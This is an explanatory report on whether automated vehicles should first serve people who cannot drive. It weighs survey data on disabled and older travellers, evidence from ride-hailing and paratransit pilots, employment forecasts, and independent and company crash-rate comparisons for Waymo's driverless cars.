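# Limited deployment of automated vehicles for people who cannot drive: risks, benefits and conditions

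## People who cannot drive, and what automated vehicles could offer them

An automated vehicle has a driving system that performs the whole driving task, at least under stated conditions. Most people would use one in place of a driver they already have, often themselves, but it could provide a driver for someone who has none, such as a person who is blind or has lost a licence after a seizure. One proposal is therefore that, while the technology's safety is still in question, operators should carry people who cannot drive before everyone else, or offer them a limited service for when other transport fails.

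The argument for starting with people who cannot drive is that a ride that matters a great deal to its passenger can justify a risk that a slightly more convenient ride cannot. The argument against is that some of these passengers could not leave a stopped vehicle without help, and that people with few other ways to travel are less able to refuse an unproven one. By late 2026, driverless taxis already carry the general public in more than a dozen American cities, so the question of whom to serve first is partly moot. It remains open for places those taxis have not reached, for operators with no record yet, and for riders whom the existing services do not accommodate.

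### Who cannot drive

Some people are unable to drive, and others are legally barred from driving. Blind people cannot drive, and partially sighted people cannot hold a licence if their eyesight is below the minimum standard set by the licensing authority. People with epilepsy may be able to drive as well as anyone else between seizures, but authorities commonly withhold their licences until they have gone some months or years without one, so many stop driving for a time and later resume. Dementia gradually reduces the ability to drive, and it can later take away the ability to book a ride or recognise the destination. Paralysis, weakness or tremor prevents some people from driving, while others manage with hand controls. Old age does not in itself prevent driving, but failing sight and slower reactions can together make it unsafe. Non-drivers also include people with no impairment, such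 as children and teenagers below the licensing age, adults who never learned, and adults whose licence a court has taken away.

People who cannot drive have little else in common. A healthy teenager without a licence needs only a ride, but a person with advanced dementia probably also needs a companion.

People who cannot drive are hard to count. A Valley News article from about 2017 on disabled and older people's hopes for self-driving cars cited more than 60 million people with impaired hearing or vision, about 3.5 million with some form of autism and 400,000 with Down syndrome. It said the number of older people who no longer drive is uncertain. The disability totals are a poor guide to how many people cannot drive, because most people with hearing loss drive, as do many with mild sight loss.

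The National Household Travel Survey, in which the US government asks people to record one day's travel, is a better guide. Its 2022 round also asked whether they had a temporary or permanent condition that made it hard to travel outside the home. *Travel Patterns of Adults With Travel-Limiting Disabilities* (Firestine, 2024), a report for the US Bureau of Transportation Statistics, estimated that 18.6 million people aged five and over, or 6.1% of that age group, had such a condition. Ten million of them were aged 18 to 64 and 7.7 million were 65 or older. People with such conditions travelled a good deal less than others their age.

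| 2022 survey day | 18–64, with travel-limiting disability | 18–64, without | 65 and over, with travel-limiting disability | 65 and over, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made no trip | 40.2% | 21.2% | 57.1% | 31.2% |
| Average trips per day | 1.7 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Drove on at least one trip | 65.9% | 93.4% | 58.1% | 94.0% |

The 65.9% in the bottom row must describe only people who travelled that day, because 40.2% of the younger disabled group made no trip at all. About two thirds of those who travelled drove. People with travel-limiting disabilities overlap only partly with people who cannot drive. A man with severe arthritis may drive every day but struggle with the walk from the car park. A blind woman who commutes easily by train may answer that she has no difficulty travelling, and an unlicensed teenager probably will. The survey also left out nursing homes and other group quarters,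 where dementia is common. The 18.6 million is therefore neither an estimate of the number of non-drivers nor an upper or lower limit on it.

The gap in staying at home also does not measure how many trips people missed because they had no ride. According to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Travel Patterns of American Adults with Disabilities* (2026), the web edition of the same report, 16.5% of the younger disabled people who made no trip and 20.0% of the older ones said they stayed in because they were disabled or housebound. Together that is about 1.5 million people on a given day. The true figure could be higher, because 34.7% declined to give a reason. But health problems such as pain or exhaustion, which an automated car does not cure, were by far the most common reason people gave for making fewer trips in the past month.

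People with and without travel-limiting disabilities both stayed at home more in 2022 than in 2017, perhaps as an after-effect of the pandemic. The gap between them hardly changed, going from about 21 percentage points to 19 in the younger age group and from 25 to 26 in the older one, so it is more reliable evidence than the shares themselves.

### How they travel now

When people with travel-limiting disabilities do not drive themselves, they mostly ride in someone else's car. Among those aged 65 and over, 49.7% of trips were as a driver, 34.3% were as a passenger in a personal vehicle, and the remaining 16% were by walking, bus, taxi and all other means. Lifts from relatives are cheap and usually come with help at the door, but they depend on another person's working hours, health and patience. Steve Mahan, a legally blind Californian who lived two miles from the nearest bus stop, relied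 on paratransit when his family was at work (Bloom, *Blind man chosen as first person to test Google's driverless car*, 2016).

Buses do not help people get to and from the stop, and they are of little use to people who live where few buses run. On the survey day, 48.3% of disabled people aged 18 to 64 in rural areas made no trip, compared with 38.6% in urban areas. Among people of the same age without disabilities, the difference was negligible and, if anything, ran the other way. The survey cannot show that a lack of buses causes this gap, but the pattern is what one would expect if it did. Blind people do use transit where it is good, but John Paré of the National Federation of the Blind told Valley News that it lacks the flexibility an automated vehicle would give.

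Taxis are the existing service most like a driverless taxi, but the fare is often an obstacle. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics found that about a third of disabled people aged 18 to 64 lived in households with incomes under $25,000 a year, and that only 10.1% of disabled people in that age group said they used ride-hailing because of their condition. An automated taxi that charged the same fare would be no easier to afford.

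Paratransit is meant to fill these gaps. It is door-to-door or kerb-to-kerb public transport for people whose disability prevents them from using ordinary buses and trains. US federal rules require transit agencies to provide it within three quarters of a mile of their fixed routes and during the same hours, but allow them to require booking the day before. Riders share the vehicle, so a short journey can involve a long detour. The service does not help people who live outside that area or need to leave in an hour. People whose only difficulty is not having a licence are not eligible.

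The most common way of coping is to go out less. In the survey, about 60% of the younger disabled group and 65% of the older one said they had cut down their day-to-day travel.

### What the vehicle must do by itself

Mahan told Bloom that he could not go anywhere in the car alone if the law required a licensed driver in it, as California's rules then did.

ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) defines six levels of driving automation, numbered 0 to 5. Level 0 has no automation. At Levels 1 and 2, the system does part of the driving and a human driver does the rest, including watching the road. From Level 3 upwards, the system does all of the driving while it is switched on, but at Level 3 somebody in the vehicle must stay ready to take over. Level 4 needs no human driver under defined conditions, and Level 5 removes the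 limit on conditions.

Levels 3 and 4 can feel identical until something goes wrong. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives the example of a Level 3 system built for slow, dense traffic on a divided highway. When the traffic clears or a snowstorm begins, the system alerts the driver to resume driving, which a blind person could not do. If nobody responds, it may do something as crude as stopping in its lane. A Level 4 system must handle the same problems without a driver's help. Even after a severe failure, such as a complete loss of power, it must bring the vehicle to a safe stop, which the standard calls a "minimal risk condition".

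According to Autonomous Vehicle International, the 2021 revision of the standard clarified that a Level 3 system may perform some of the fallback itself and that a Level 4 system may send some alerts to people on board. The difference is whether the design relies on a person. Under the standard, a driver who stops watching the road is still the driver. A Level 3 car carrying only a non-driver is therefore still a Level 3 car, and nobody on board can do the job its design requires of a person.

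An operator can employ someone to do that job. Wayve, a British company, received 15 private hire licences in London in August 2026 for rides with a safety driver in every car (Popa, 2026, *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*). A non-driver can use such a service like any taxi, and using safety drivers may be a sensible way to test it. But the service still needs a licensed human in every vehicle, so it doesn't reduce the shortage or cost of drivers.

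A Level 4 system drives only within its operating domain, which consists of the roads, areas, speeds, hours and weather for which engineers designed it and in which the authorities allow it to work. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the example of a feature meant for one particular neighbourhood in good weather. Passengers notice the operating domain mainly as the boundary of the service area, beyond which they cannot get a ride from home. In October 2026 Waymo, the driverless taxi company that grew out of Google's self-driving car project, extended its Los Angeles area down the coast to Torrance and its Nashville area south to include the zoo, as Lambert reported in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026).

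An operating domain can also shrink. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026 and began gradually restoring access at the end of July, according to Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). Such an interruption would be harder for a passenger who had arranged a job or a course of hospital treatment around the service than for one with a car at home.

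Level 4 vehicles also receive remote assistance, in which staff at a distance advise the vehicle or its passengers but do not drive the vehicle moment by moment. Hubbard counted 161,824 remote assistance stops by Waymo's vehicles in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about 4 for every 100 rides. That ratio probably overstates how often passengers experience a stop, because nearly half of the miles had no rider aboard. If the stops were spread evenly across all miles, passengers would experience about 2 per 100 rides, given an average ride of 4.25 miles. A regular commuter would then experience several a year. Even a routine stop may alarm a passenger who cannot see the road or hear the staff member.

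### From one ride in Austin to a public service

Mahan was the first person to ride alone on public roads in a car that could drive itself. On 20 October 2015, according to Waymo (2023), he travelled through residential streets in Austin, Texas, in a small prototype called Firefly. The car had no steering wheel or pedals, according to KERA News' *Ghost Ride* (2016). Mahan had sat in the driver's seat of Google's automated Prius in 2012, with a test driver beside him and a police escort, and had ridden again in 2014 in a closed car park. The Austin ride had no escort or test driver. Waymo's *On the road with self-driving car user number one* (2016) describes a route with four-way stops, a school bus, a pedestrian with a pushchair and left turns across oncoming traffic. He had not been alone in a car for 12 years.

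The ride showed that a blind man could travel by car with nobody else on board, but a single demonstration, with the passenger and day chosen by the company, could not establish that such journeys were generally safe. Google did not treat it as proof either. Its fleet drove another million miles with test drivers over the following months, and Waymo did not announce until about two years after the ride that it would remove the person from the driver's seat in Arizona. When the company later ran services in Phoenix and San Francisco, it opened them to the general public and reserved nothing for people in Mahan's position.

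Driverless services have grown quickly since then. Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September 2026, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). It opened in Las Vegas two weeks later. By then the company had reported more than 20 million trips and crash rates far below those of human drivers. In California alone, it gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in September. Tesla runs cars without a supervisor in several cities in Texas and Florida, and Zoox carries passengers in Las Vegas.

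Driverless taxis are less evenly available outside the United States. Apollo Go, the driverless taxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, had reached 30 cities by October 2026, as 杨 reported in *百度Q3财报* (2026), but that total includes cities where it was only testing, such as London. It sells fully driverless rides in Dubai, and its driverless orders in Shenzhen grew by about 170% in one quarter. Popa noted in mid-September that no operator yet had permission to sell driverless rides to the public in London. Cities where these rides are not yet on sale can still choose which passengers to serve first.

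### Forms a limited service could take

The most restrictive choice is a service for non-drivers only. Riders would register and show that they are unable or not allowed to drive. This keeps the fleet small, and every trip goes to someone who could not have driven instead. However, somebody has to check eligibility, which for many people means disclosing a medical condition. Vehicles would also have to drive farther between riders, who would be spread thinly across a city. Hubbard found that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California carried no rider in the third quarter of 2026, even with more than a million rides a month. Empty miles expose third parties, the people on or near the road who are not in the vehicle, to some risk without taking anyone anywhere. A small specialised fleet might drive a larger share of its miles empty than a large general one.

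A priority service is open to everyone but serves non-drivers first when vehicles are scarce or a new area opens. More than 100,000 people had registered interest before Waymo opened in Las Vegas, and an operator could rank a list like that by need instead of by sign-up date. The additional riders help pay for the fleet, but they also add many more vehicle miles, most of them for people who had other ways to travel. A priority service therefore limits exposure to crashes much less than a service only for non-drivers.

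A backup service offers an automated ride when a person's usual transport is unavailable, for instance because the daughter who usually drives them is ill or the paratransit van has not come. The trips would be few, but many of them would matter a great deal. The service may be unavailable when many people need it at once, because a snowstorm that stops the buses may also be outside the automated vehicles' operating domain. Vehicles kept available for rare trips also earn little.

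An assistive service combines the automated ride with human or technical help in booking, boarding, riding and getting out. It fits best within paratransit, where an agency already decides who qualifies and takes bookings by telephone. Automation would replace only the driving, and an attendant might still ride along. This version is the most likely to reach people with dementia and people who need help getting from the front door to the seat, but it also saves the least labour. Many of its rides would replace trips that a paratransit driver would otherwise have provided, and fewer would be new trips.

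An operator or a city could combine these, for example by running a backup service inside a paratransit programme. All four differ from a general service with accessibility duties, in which anyone may ride and the law or the operating permit requires the company to make its vehicles, app and staff accessible to disabled people. Those duties determine what the service must be able to do, whereas the limited versions determine who may use it or who gets priority. In the 2022 survey, 9.4% of people with travel-limiting disabilities used a manual wheelchair or scooter and 8.8% used a motorised one. A service reserved for non-drivers would still be unable to carry many of these people if its vehicles could not take a passenger seated in a wheelchair, as many in current fleets cannot. A general service with ramps would carry them but give them no priority.

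## What a trip is worth to someone who cannot drive

The case for serving non-drivers first depends on their trips being worth more than other people's, but operators usually do not know why their passengers are travelling. Researchers have therefore tried to measure the value of better transport indirectly, by looking at what people do, what they earn, what they pay and how healthy they are when they have it and when they lose it.

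### What to count

The simplest measure is the number of trips, with new trips counted separately from those that replace trips by other means. A new trip is worth whatever the passenger gains by reaching the destination. A replacement trip is worth only the difference between the two ways of getting there, such as an hour saved or a lower fare. That difference can still matter a good deal. Sarah Funes, a Californian who is partially blind and partially paralysed, could already travel with human ride-hailing drivers. In The Star's *Blind Waymo users revel in the joy of riding alone* (2026), she said she liked driverless cars because she could be alone in them and they don't discriminate.

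Some of the benefit goes to carers who would otherwise do the driving. If a driverless taxi takes a man to his physiotherapist, his daughter may be able to work that afternoon, unless he needs someone with him at the clinic. A count of new trips would miss this benefit. Shu and Woo (2025), in *Applications of Self-Driving Vehicles in an Aging Population*, expect automated vehicles to relieve carers of a great many such journeys, but they do not estimate how many hours this would save.

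Researchers who study ageing also use "life-space mobility", a measure of how far from home a person gets in everyday life. Maresova, Krejcar and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and opportunity in mobility among older adults*, describe a related model with seven zones, ranging from a person's own room to the whole world. They report that life-space mobility predicts cognitive decline, readmission to hospital and admission to a nursing home. The measure is useful here because it would capture the change when someone who never left their street starts going into town once a week, which hardly alters an average trip count. But low life-space mobility may not cause these outcomes. Heart failure, for example, can both keep a woman at home and put her in a nursing home, and better transport would not treat it.

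Economists usually value a trip at the most the passenger would pay for it. If a trip raises her wellbeing by *u* and an extra dollar would raise it by *m*, she will pay at most about *u*/*m*. An extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so *m* is larger for the poor person and she will pay less for a trip that benefits them equally. On the common assumption that *m* is inversely proportional to income, a woman living on $20,000 a year would pay a fifth as much for such a trip as a woman living on $100,000. An operator that ranked passengers by willingness to pay would send the car to the richer woman.

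Fares already limit how much disabled people use these services. Heydarian, Whistler and Silverman (2026) surveyed 1,735 American adults between July and October 2025 for *Navigating Toward AI*, a report for the American Foundation for the Blind. Of these, 165 had ridden in an automated vehicle. Only 36% of the disabled riders said they could pay for such a ride whenever they wanted or needed one, and 22% said they could not afford another, compared with 38% and 14% of riders without disabilities. With so few riders, those differences could easily be due to chance. Disabled people in general are probably less able to pay than these riders were, because 72% of all survey respondents had a bachelor's degree and 79% had worked in the past two years.

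Willingness to pay is an incomplete measure in other ways. Someone with advanced dementia may be unable to say what a visit to her sister is worth. People can also benefit from a ride they rarely take, because knowing that one is available may let them accept a job they would otherwise lose if the paratransit van kept coming late.

### What happens when older people stop driving

Much of the evidence that losing transport harms people comes from studies of older people who stopped driving. *Driving Cessation Is Associated with Poorer Mental Health* (Stinchcombe, Marchese and colleagues, 2019) compared 1,415 former drivers with 44,694 current drivers in a Canadian study of people aged 45 to 85. The former drivers had at least twice the odds of depression, even after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, self-rated physical health, social support and community participation.

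Former drivers also see less of other people. *Driving Cessation and Social Participation in Late Life* (Qin, 2020) reviewed seven American studies. Six linked stopping driving to at least one aspect of social participation, such as volunteering, leisure activities or how often people saw others. The studies measured participation in too many different ways to combine their results into one effect size. Shu and Woo add that other research has linked stopping driving to declining physical and cognitive health, admission to long-term care and earlier death.

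It is hard to tell how much harm comes from giving up driving, because the illness that makes people stop can also cause the harm. After a stroke, a man may give up his car, become depressed and move into a nursing home, all because of the stroke. In the data he looks like someone harmed by losing his car, but free taxi rides might have changed very little for him. *Frailty and poor physical functioning as risk factors for driving cessation* (Mielenz, Jia and colleagues, 2024) studied how poor health leads people to give up driving.

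Depression can also come before someone stops driving. *Health Status and Driving Among Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, by Stinchcombe and colleagues, reports that older people diagnosed with depression were 3.64 times more likely to have stopped driving than those without a diagnosis. People who needed help with everyday tasks were 1.67 times more likely to have stopped. The data came from a single round of the Canadian study, so they cannot show whether the depression or the end of driving came first.

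Adjusting for health helps only as far as the questionnaire measures it, and of two people who both call their health "fair", one may be much sicker than the other. Adjusting for community participation can also hide part of the harm of losing a car, for example if a woman becomes depressed because she can no longer get to her choir. The real effect could therefore be smaller or larger than a doubling of the odds.

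It is also unclear how much of the harm a ride would undo. The review *Select physical performance measures and driving outcomes in older adults* cites research in which people who cut down or stopped driving were at greater risk of worsening depressive symptoms even when their spouse could drive them. They may have disliked having to ask for rides, in which case a driverless taxi might help more than a spouse who drives. Or they may have missed driving itself, in which case a driverless taxi would also be a poor substitute.

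These studies also leave out people who never drove. *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025) describes focus groups of blind and partially sighted people without licences. Ten had lost their sight over time, six had been blind or partially sighted from birth, and only seven had ever legally driven. For the others, an automated car would not restore a lost ability to drive, so its value to them has to be estimated from evidence about rides.

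### What happens when people get better rides

A better test is to give people rides and see what changes. Ride-hailing with human drivers can be used for this test because it provides nearly everything a driverless taxi does, although the drivers sometimes also help with bags.

*Driving Inclusion* (Gentry, 2024) used Uber's arrival in American cities to estimate how ride-hailing affects employment among disabled people. Gentry took census survey data from 2006 to 2016 on disabled adults aged 22 to 54 in about 400 counties, and compared changes in cities that Uber had just entered with changes over the same years in cities it entered later. By this comparison, employment among disabled people rose by 1.4 percentage points, or 3.3%, and the share receiving public assistance fell by 1 point. Jobs driving for Uber do not seem to explain this, because the share of disabled people working in transport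 occupations did not change.

The gains were uneven. Employment rose by 1.9 points among people with impaired sight or hearing, but Gentry found little sign of an effect on work among people with cognitive or self-care difficulties and no clear effect at ages 55 to 67. Most of the new jobs paid very little, and average total income did not measurably change because lower benefits offset most of the higher wages. Almost all the improvement came in places with poor public transport. Gentry suggests that Uber worked as "reliability insurance", meaning that people kept their usual way of getting to work and called a car when it failed. That is encouraging for a service designed as a backup.

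Gentry had no data on who took an Uber, so her estimates are of the average effect of living in a city with the service, across users and non-users. She also found that marriage rates among disabled people rose by 1.7 points, more than employment did. It is surprising that a taxi app would do this within about three years, which raises the suspicion that these cities were also changing in some other way. Gentry checked for this and found that outcomes in the two groups of cities had moved in parallel before Uber arrived, and that disabled people did not move to the cities that got it first.

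Even if her figures are right, a driverless taxi would not produce the same gain in a city where Uber already operates. It would add only what it does better than Uber, such as a lower fare or a private ride. The gain should be largest where people have neither good buses nor affordable taxis, but driverless services have mostly launched elsewhere.

Boston tried something closer to a limited service. In October 2016 its transit agency, the MBTA, began subsidising Uber and Lyft rides for its paratransit customers. According to the National Academies' *Case Study Summaries*, the pilot took the first 400 customers to register and allowed each of them 20 trips a month. The customer paid the first $2 of the fare, the agency paid up to the next $13, and the customer paid anything above $15. Subcontractors supplied wheelchair-accessible vehicles. CommonWealth Beacon reported that the group took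 10,000 trips in five months. That is an average of five a month each, a quarter of their allowance.

Mass Transit's *Governor Baker, MBTA Celebrate Expansion of The RIDE's On-Demand Paratransit Service* reported that, in the pilot's results up to February 2017, paratransit trips fell by 18% while combined trips on paratransit and ride-hailing rose by 28%. If both percentages have the same base, every 100 paratransit trips before the pilot became 82 paratransit trips and 46 ride-hailing trips. Of those 46, 18 replaced paratransit trips and 28, or about 60%, were new to the agency. Some of the 28 probably replaced journeys by bus or in a relative's car, so the share that people would not otherwise have made was probably below 60%.

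Customers saved an average of 34 minutes on each ride-hailing trip and paid $4.38 instead of $5.25. The agency paid $9 per trip instead of $31, but its total bill fell by only 6% because people travelled more. Without the additional trips, it would have saved roughly twice as much. Those trips provide most of the benefit to non-drivers, but an agency that wants to cut costs may see them as a problem.

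The Boston pilot had no comparison group, and the first 400 people to sign up were presumably among the keenest. Urbanism Next's *Optimizing ADA Paratransit Operation with Taxis and Ride Share Programs*, which covers the pilot up to March 2018, found that younger customers who could walk were the most likely to use ride-hailing. Subsidised rides do not always work so well. The MBTA (2019) graded its own experiments and gave the ride-hailing pilot a B, but another scheme, which offered free bus and train travel and subsidised taxis, a D.

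The National Academies' *Why Should Communities Improve Transportation to Health Care?* reports that between 10% and 50% of patients call transport a barrier to care, depending on the study. At one children's clinic, 51% of parents gave it as the reason for a missed appointment. But offering free rides made almost no difference to missed appointments in a Philadelphia trial by the physician Krisda Chaiyachati and others. The trial covered 786 people on Medicaid, the public insurance for Americans with low incomes. Patients were offered free ride-hailing trips to primary care or received usual care, depending on whether their reminder call fell on an even or an odd date. Those offered rides missed 36.5% of their appointments, and the others missed 36.7%.

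One possible reason is that some patients already had a ride, since Medicaid pays for trips to appointments, nearly 104 million of them in the 2013 financial year. Others may have forgotten, felt too ill or been unable to leave work. The trial also did not select people who were unable to drive, for whom a free ride might have mattered more. Still, its result is a reason not to assume that everyone who blames transport for a missed appointment would attend if offered a ride.

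Only one of these pilots used automated vehicles. RideChoice, a programme in the Phoenix area, already subsidised taxi and ride-hailing trips for people aged 65 and over and people eligible for paratransit. The transit agency Valley Metro added Waymo's cars to the choices (Federal Transit Administration, *An Evaluation of the Valley Metro–Waymo Automated Vehicle RideChoice Mobility on Demand*, 2021). The pilot ran from September 2019 to March 2020 (Waymo, 2021). Participants paid $3, the same as for any other RideChoice trip. They had to get to and from the car by themselves or with their own attendant (Arizona State University, *Valley Metro*).

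Fronteras Desk's *Report Shows East Valley Seniors, ADA Riders Prefer Autonomous Vehicles* reported that participants preferred the automated cars to taxis and ordinary ride-hailing, did more activities outside the home, and said they would be comfortable riding without a Waymo employee. The fare was the same, so price cannot explain the preference. But the participants had chosen to take part, and because an employee sat in the driver's seat on every trip, they were predicting how they would feel without one.

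### Two million jobs and $19 billion

The Ruderman Family Foundation's *The Ruderman White Paper* (January 2017) contains the most ambitious figures for what automated vehicles could do for disabled people. It said that easing transport obstacles would open employment opportunities to about 2 million disabled people and save $19 billion a year in health spending on missed appointments. Henry Claypool, a disability policy specialist at the University of California, San Francisco, wrote it with Amitai Bin-Nun and Jeff Gerlach of Securing America's Future Energy (SAFE), a group that campaigns to reduce American dependence on oil.

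Both sponsors had a cause to promote. The foundation campaigns for disabled people's inclusion, and Securing America's Future Energy (2017) said in its press release that it wanted automated vehicles deployed "as soon and as safely as possible". These aims are a reason to examine the assumptions behind the figures, though they don't make the figures wrong.

The $19 billion estimate is based on more than 11 million appointments a year that people miss for lack of transport (Public News Service, 2017). That works out at about $1,700 per appointment. An unused half-hour of a doctor's time costs far less, so most of the sum must come from illnesses that get worse when treatment is late. This does happen, for instance when a diabetic patient's foot ulcer goes untreated. But the National Academies cite a review which concluded that research had not established how much these missed appointments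 cost. The estimate also assumes that people will turn up if they have a ride, but in Philadelphia, offering rides did not increase attendance.

The 2 million are "opportunities", a weaker claim than 2 million jobs, because someone who can reach a workplace still needs an employer to hire them. ASPE, the planning office of the US health department, used data from 1994 and 1995 to look at disabled people who were out of work but likely to be able to work. Among those who had difficulty looking for a job, 29% mentioned a lack of transport and 53% a lack of suitable jobs.

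Gentry's results allow a rough check of the 2017 forecast of 2 million. She puts disabled people at about 10.5% of Americans of prime working age, or around 15 million people. If their employment rate rose by 1.4 percentage points, about 200,000 more people would be in work, a tenth of the forecast. The comparison is a little unfair to the forecast, because Uber charges full fares and most of its cars cannot carry a person seated in a wheelchair. A cheap automated service with ramps might do considerably better, but its effect would have to be about ten times as large to match the forecast.

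Later estimates are higher. The National Disability Institute (2023), working with Cruise, a driverless taxi company that General Motors owned, estimated that automated vehicles would add 4.4 million jobs for disabled people and $867 billion to national output in a "moderate" scenario. The estimate assumes that the vehicles are accessible and affordable, which is a large condition. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024.

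Nobody can yet check either forecast against employment figures, because so few people have used the vehicles. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) takes its figure from a February 2026 survey, more than nine years after the first forecast. Even in Los Angeles, where Waymo operates, the USC Schaeffer Center found that only 5% of residents had used a driverless taxi in the past year, while 28% had used ride-hailing with a driver. The driverless taxi users were mostly younger and better educated than other residents.

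### How non-drivers use driverless taxis so far

Blind people are the most enthusiastic about automated vehicles. In the survey by Heydarian and colleagues, 47% of blind and partially sighted people called the development of these vehicles "extremely important", compared with 12% of sighted people. Among non-drivers, 66% thought it at least somewhat important, compared with 37% of drivers. But non-drivers cared even more about public transport, which 96% called extremely important.

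Enthusiasm for automated vehicles has not always led to use. Only 9 of the 159 people with physical disabilities in the survey (6%) had ever ridden in one, although 68 of the 159 did not drive. The share was 10% among people with other disabilities and 11% among people with none. Many wheelchair users cannot get into the current cars, so they cannot benefit from the trips, however well the cars drive. Several of the survey's riders had tried an automated vehicle while travelling but could not use one at home. Of all the riders, 41% had been in a "self-driving" Tesla, which in the summer of 2025 often had a person at the wheel and so would not help someone who has no driver.

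Older people were much less keen when researchers asked them a few years earlier. For *Older Adult Willingness to Use Fully Autonomous Vehicle (FAV) Ride Sharing*, Siegfried, Bayne and colleagues (2021) spoke to 124 people aged 65 and over in 2019. About 59% were unwilling to take a driverless ride and 21% were willing. Nearly half of the unwilling cited worries about safety and technology. Thirteen people wanted a driver in the car, and three said they wanted the conversation. For them, a driverless taxi would remove part of what makes a trip worthwhile. Nearly three quarters of the group still had a licence, though, and hardly any could have tried a driverless taxi by then. People might answer differently once they had no other way to get to the shops.

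Very little evidence yet shows how many of the driverless trips non-drivers take are ones they would not otherwise have made. In 2022 UMTRI, the University of Michigan's transport research institute, found that past automated-vehicle projects lacked formal evaluations of whether they improved people's mobility, access to health care or quality of life. More recent usage data mostly describe the general public. *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026), by the market research company YipitData, compares 268 Uber customers who had started using Waymo with 9,493 in the same cities who had not. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, both groups cut their Uber trips at nearly the same rate, while the Waymo users' total ride-hailing trips rose by 11%.

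Waymo therefore seems to have added to these customers' ride-hailing more than it replaced Uber. They may not have gone out more, though, since some of the added rides may have replaced trips by car or bus. An earlier Californian study of ride-hailing with human drivers, reported by 48 Hills, followed 9,600 people through a phone app and found that only 5.8% of the rides were trips that would not otherwise have happened. The share was probably much higher among Boston's paratransit customers, since many of them had previously had to book a day ahead. If non-drivers resemble those customers more than they resemble the general public, a service reserved for non-drivers would produce more new trips per mile driven than one open to everyone, provided that its vehicles drove few enough of those miles empty.

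## How often automated vehicles crash, and what the figures leave out

The case for offering a trip in an automated vehicle depends on how likely the vehicle is to crash, as well as on how much the trip is worth. Nearly all the good evidence on crash risk concerns one company, Waymo. American operators must report crashes to the federal government but not the miles they drive, and calculating a crash rate requires both. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, while its competitors publish none or too little to use.

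### The Insurance Institute's comparison

The most careful independent study is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that American car insurers fund. The study compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024.

The researchers started with 1,692 reports that companies had filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Companies often file several reports on one crash, so these covered 977 separate incidents. The researchers removed 239 that happened off public roads or while a person was driving, or that were not crashes, such as a parking-gate arm coming down on a car. They also removed two with descriptions too incomplete to use, which left 736.

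Most of the 736 incidents were trivial. Police records of human crashes omit most scrapes, so counting every scrape against Waymo would have made its cars look worse than they are. The researchers therefore judged from each description whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police, ignoring the expensive sensors and the company name on the car. An airbag going off was enough to count, but a complaint of pain from somebody who then left the scene usually wasn't. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they counted every "maybe" as a yes. By this standard, 159 incidents, or 22%, were serious enough to report. Waymo's cars accounted for 89 of them, 64 with no driver in the car.

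Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers covered about 222 billion non-freeway miles in the same urban areas and years. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than theirs (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%), and its injury crash rate was 81% lower (68% to 89%).

| City | Waymo's driverless miles (millions) | Waymo's reportable crashes | Waymo's crashes per million miles | Human drivers' crashes per million miles | Difference |
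|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

Waymo had two crashes in Austin, where human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance, and these numbers are too small to tell us much. In San Francisco, its 25 crashes are enough to suggest a real but modest advantage. Allowing for chance, the true reduction there could be anything from about 4% to 58%. The four cities contribute very different shares of the human and the Waymo miles, but this has little effect on the overall result. At each city's own human crash rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 192 crashes in total, and they had 64, which is 67% fewer.

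The study's obvious weakness is that the researchers had to judge which incidents a reasonable person would report, but many of those judgements would have to be wrong to reverse the result. At the overall human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 reportable crashes. The researchers set aside 308 driverless incidents as too minor, and about 140 of those would have to be reportable for the two rates to be equal. The study also relies on Waymo for its mileage figures, and two of the researchers had earlier written a checklist for such research with Waymo staff.

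Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front in only two of the two-vehicle crashes, 91% below the rate for human drivers. Other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind in 13 of these crashes. Crashes with cyclists happened at about the same rate as for human drivers, but there were only three.

Teoh and colleagues viewed the cars much more favorably than the federal data. They concluded that reading reports by hand cannot keep up as fleets grow. They want companies to report mileage by month and place, and NHTSA to identify one main record per crash and stop companies from blacking out whole descriptions. IIHS president David Harkey said in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

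### Waymo's own figures and insurance claims

Waymo has published its own comparison, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in the same four cities and Atlanta. The company estimated how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% |
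| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% |
| Injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Injured cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| Injured motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% |

The larger sample settles some questions that the IIHS study could not, such as whether the cars are safer around cyclists. The 95% figure is less certain than it looks because the count of three could rise. Waymo relies on police reports to classify serious injuries and marks a case as unknown if it has not obtained the report.

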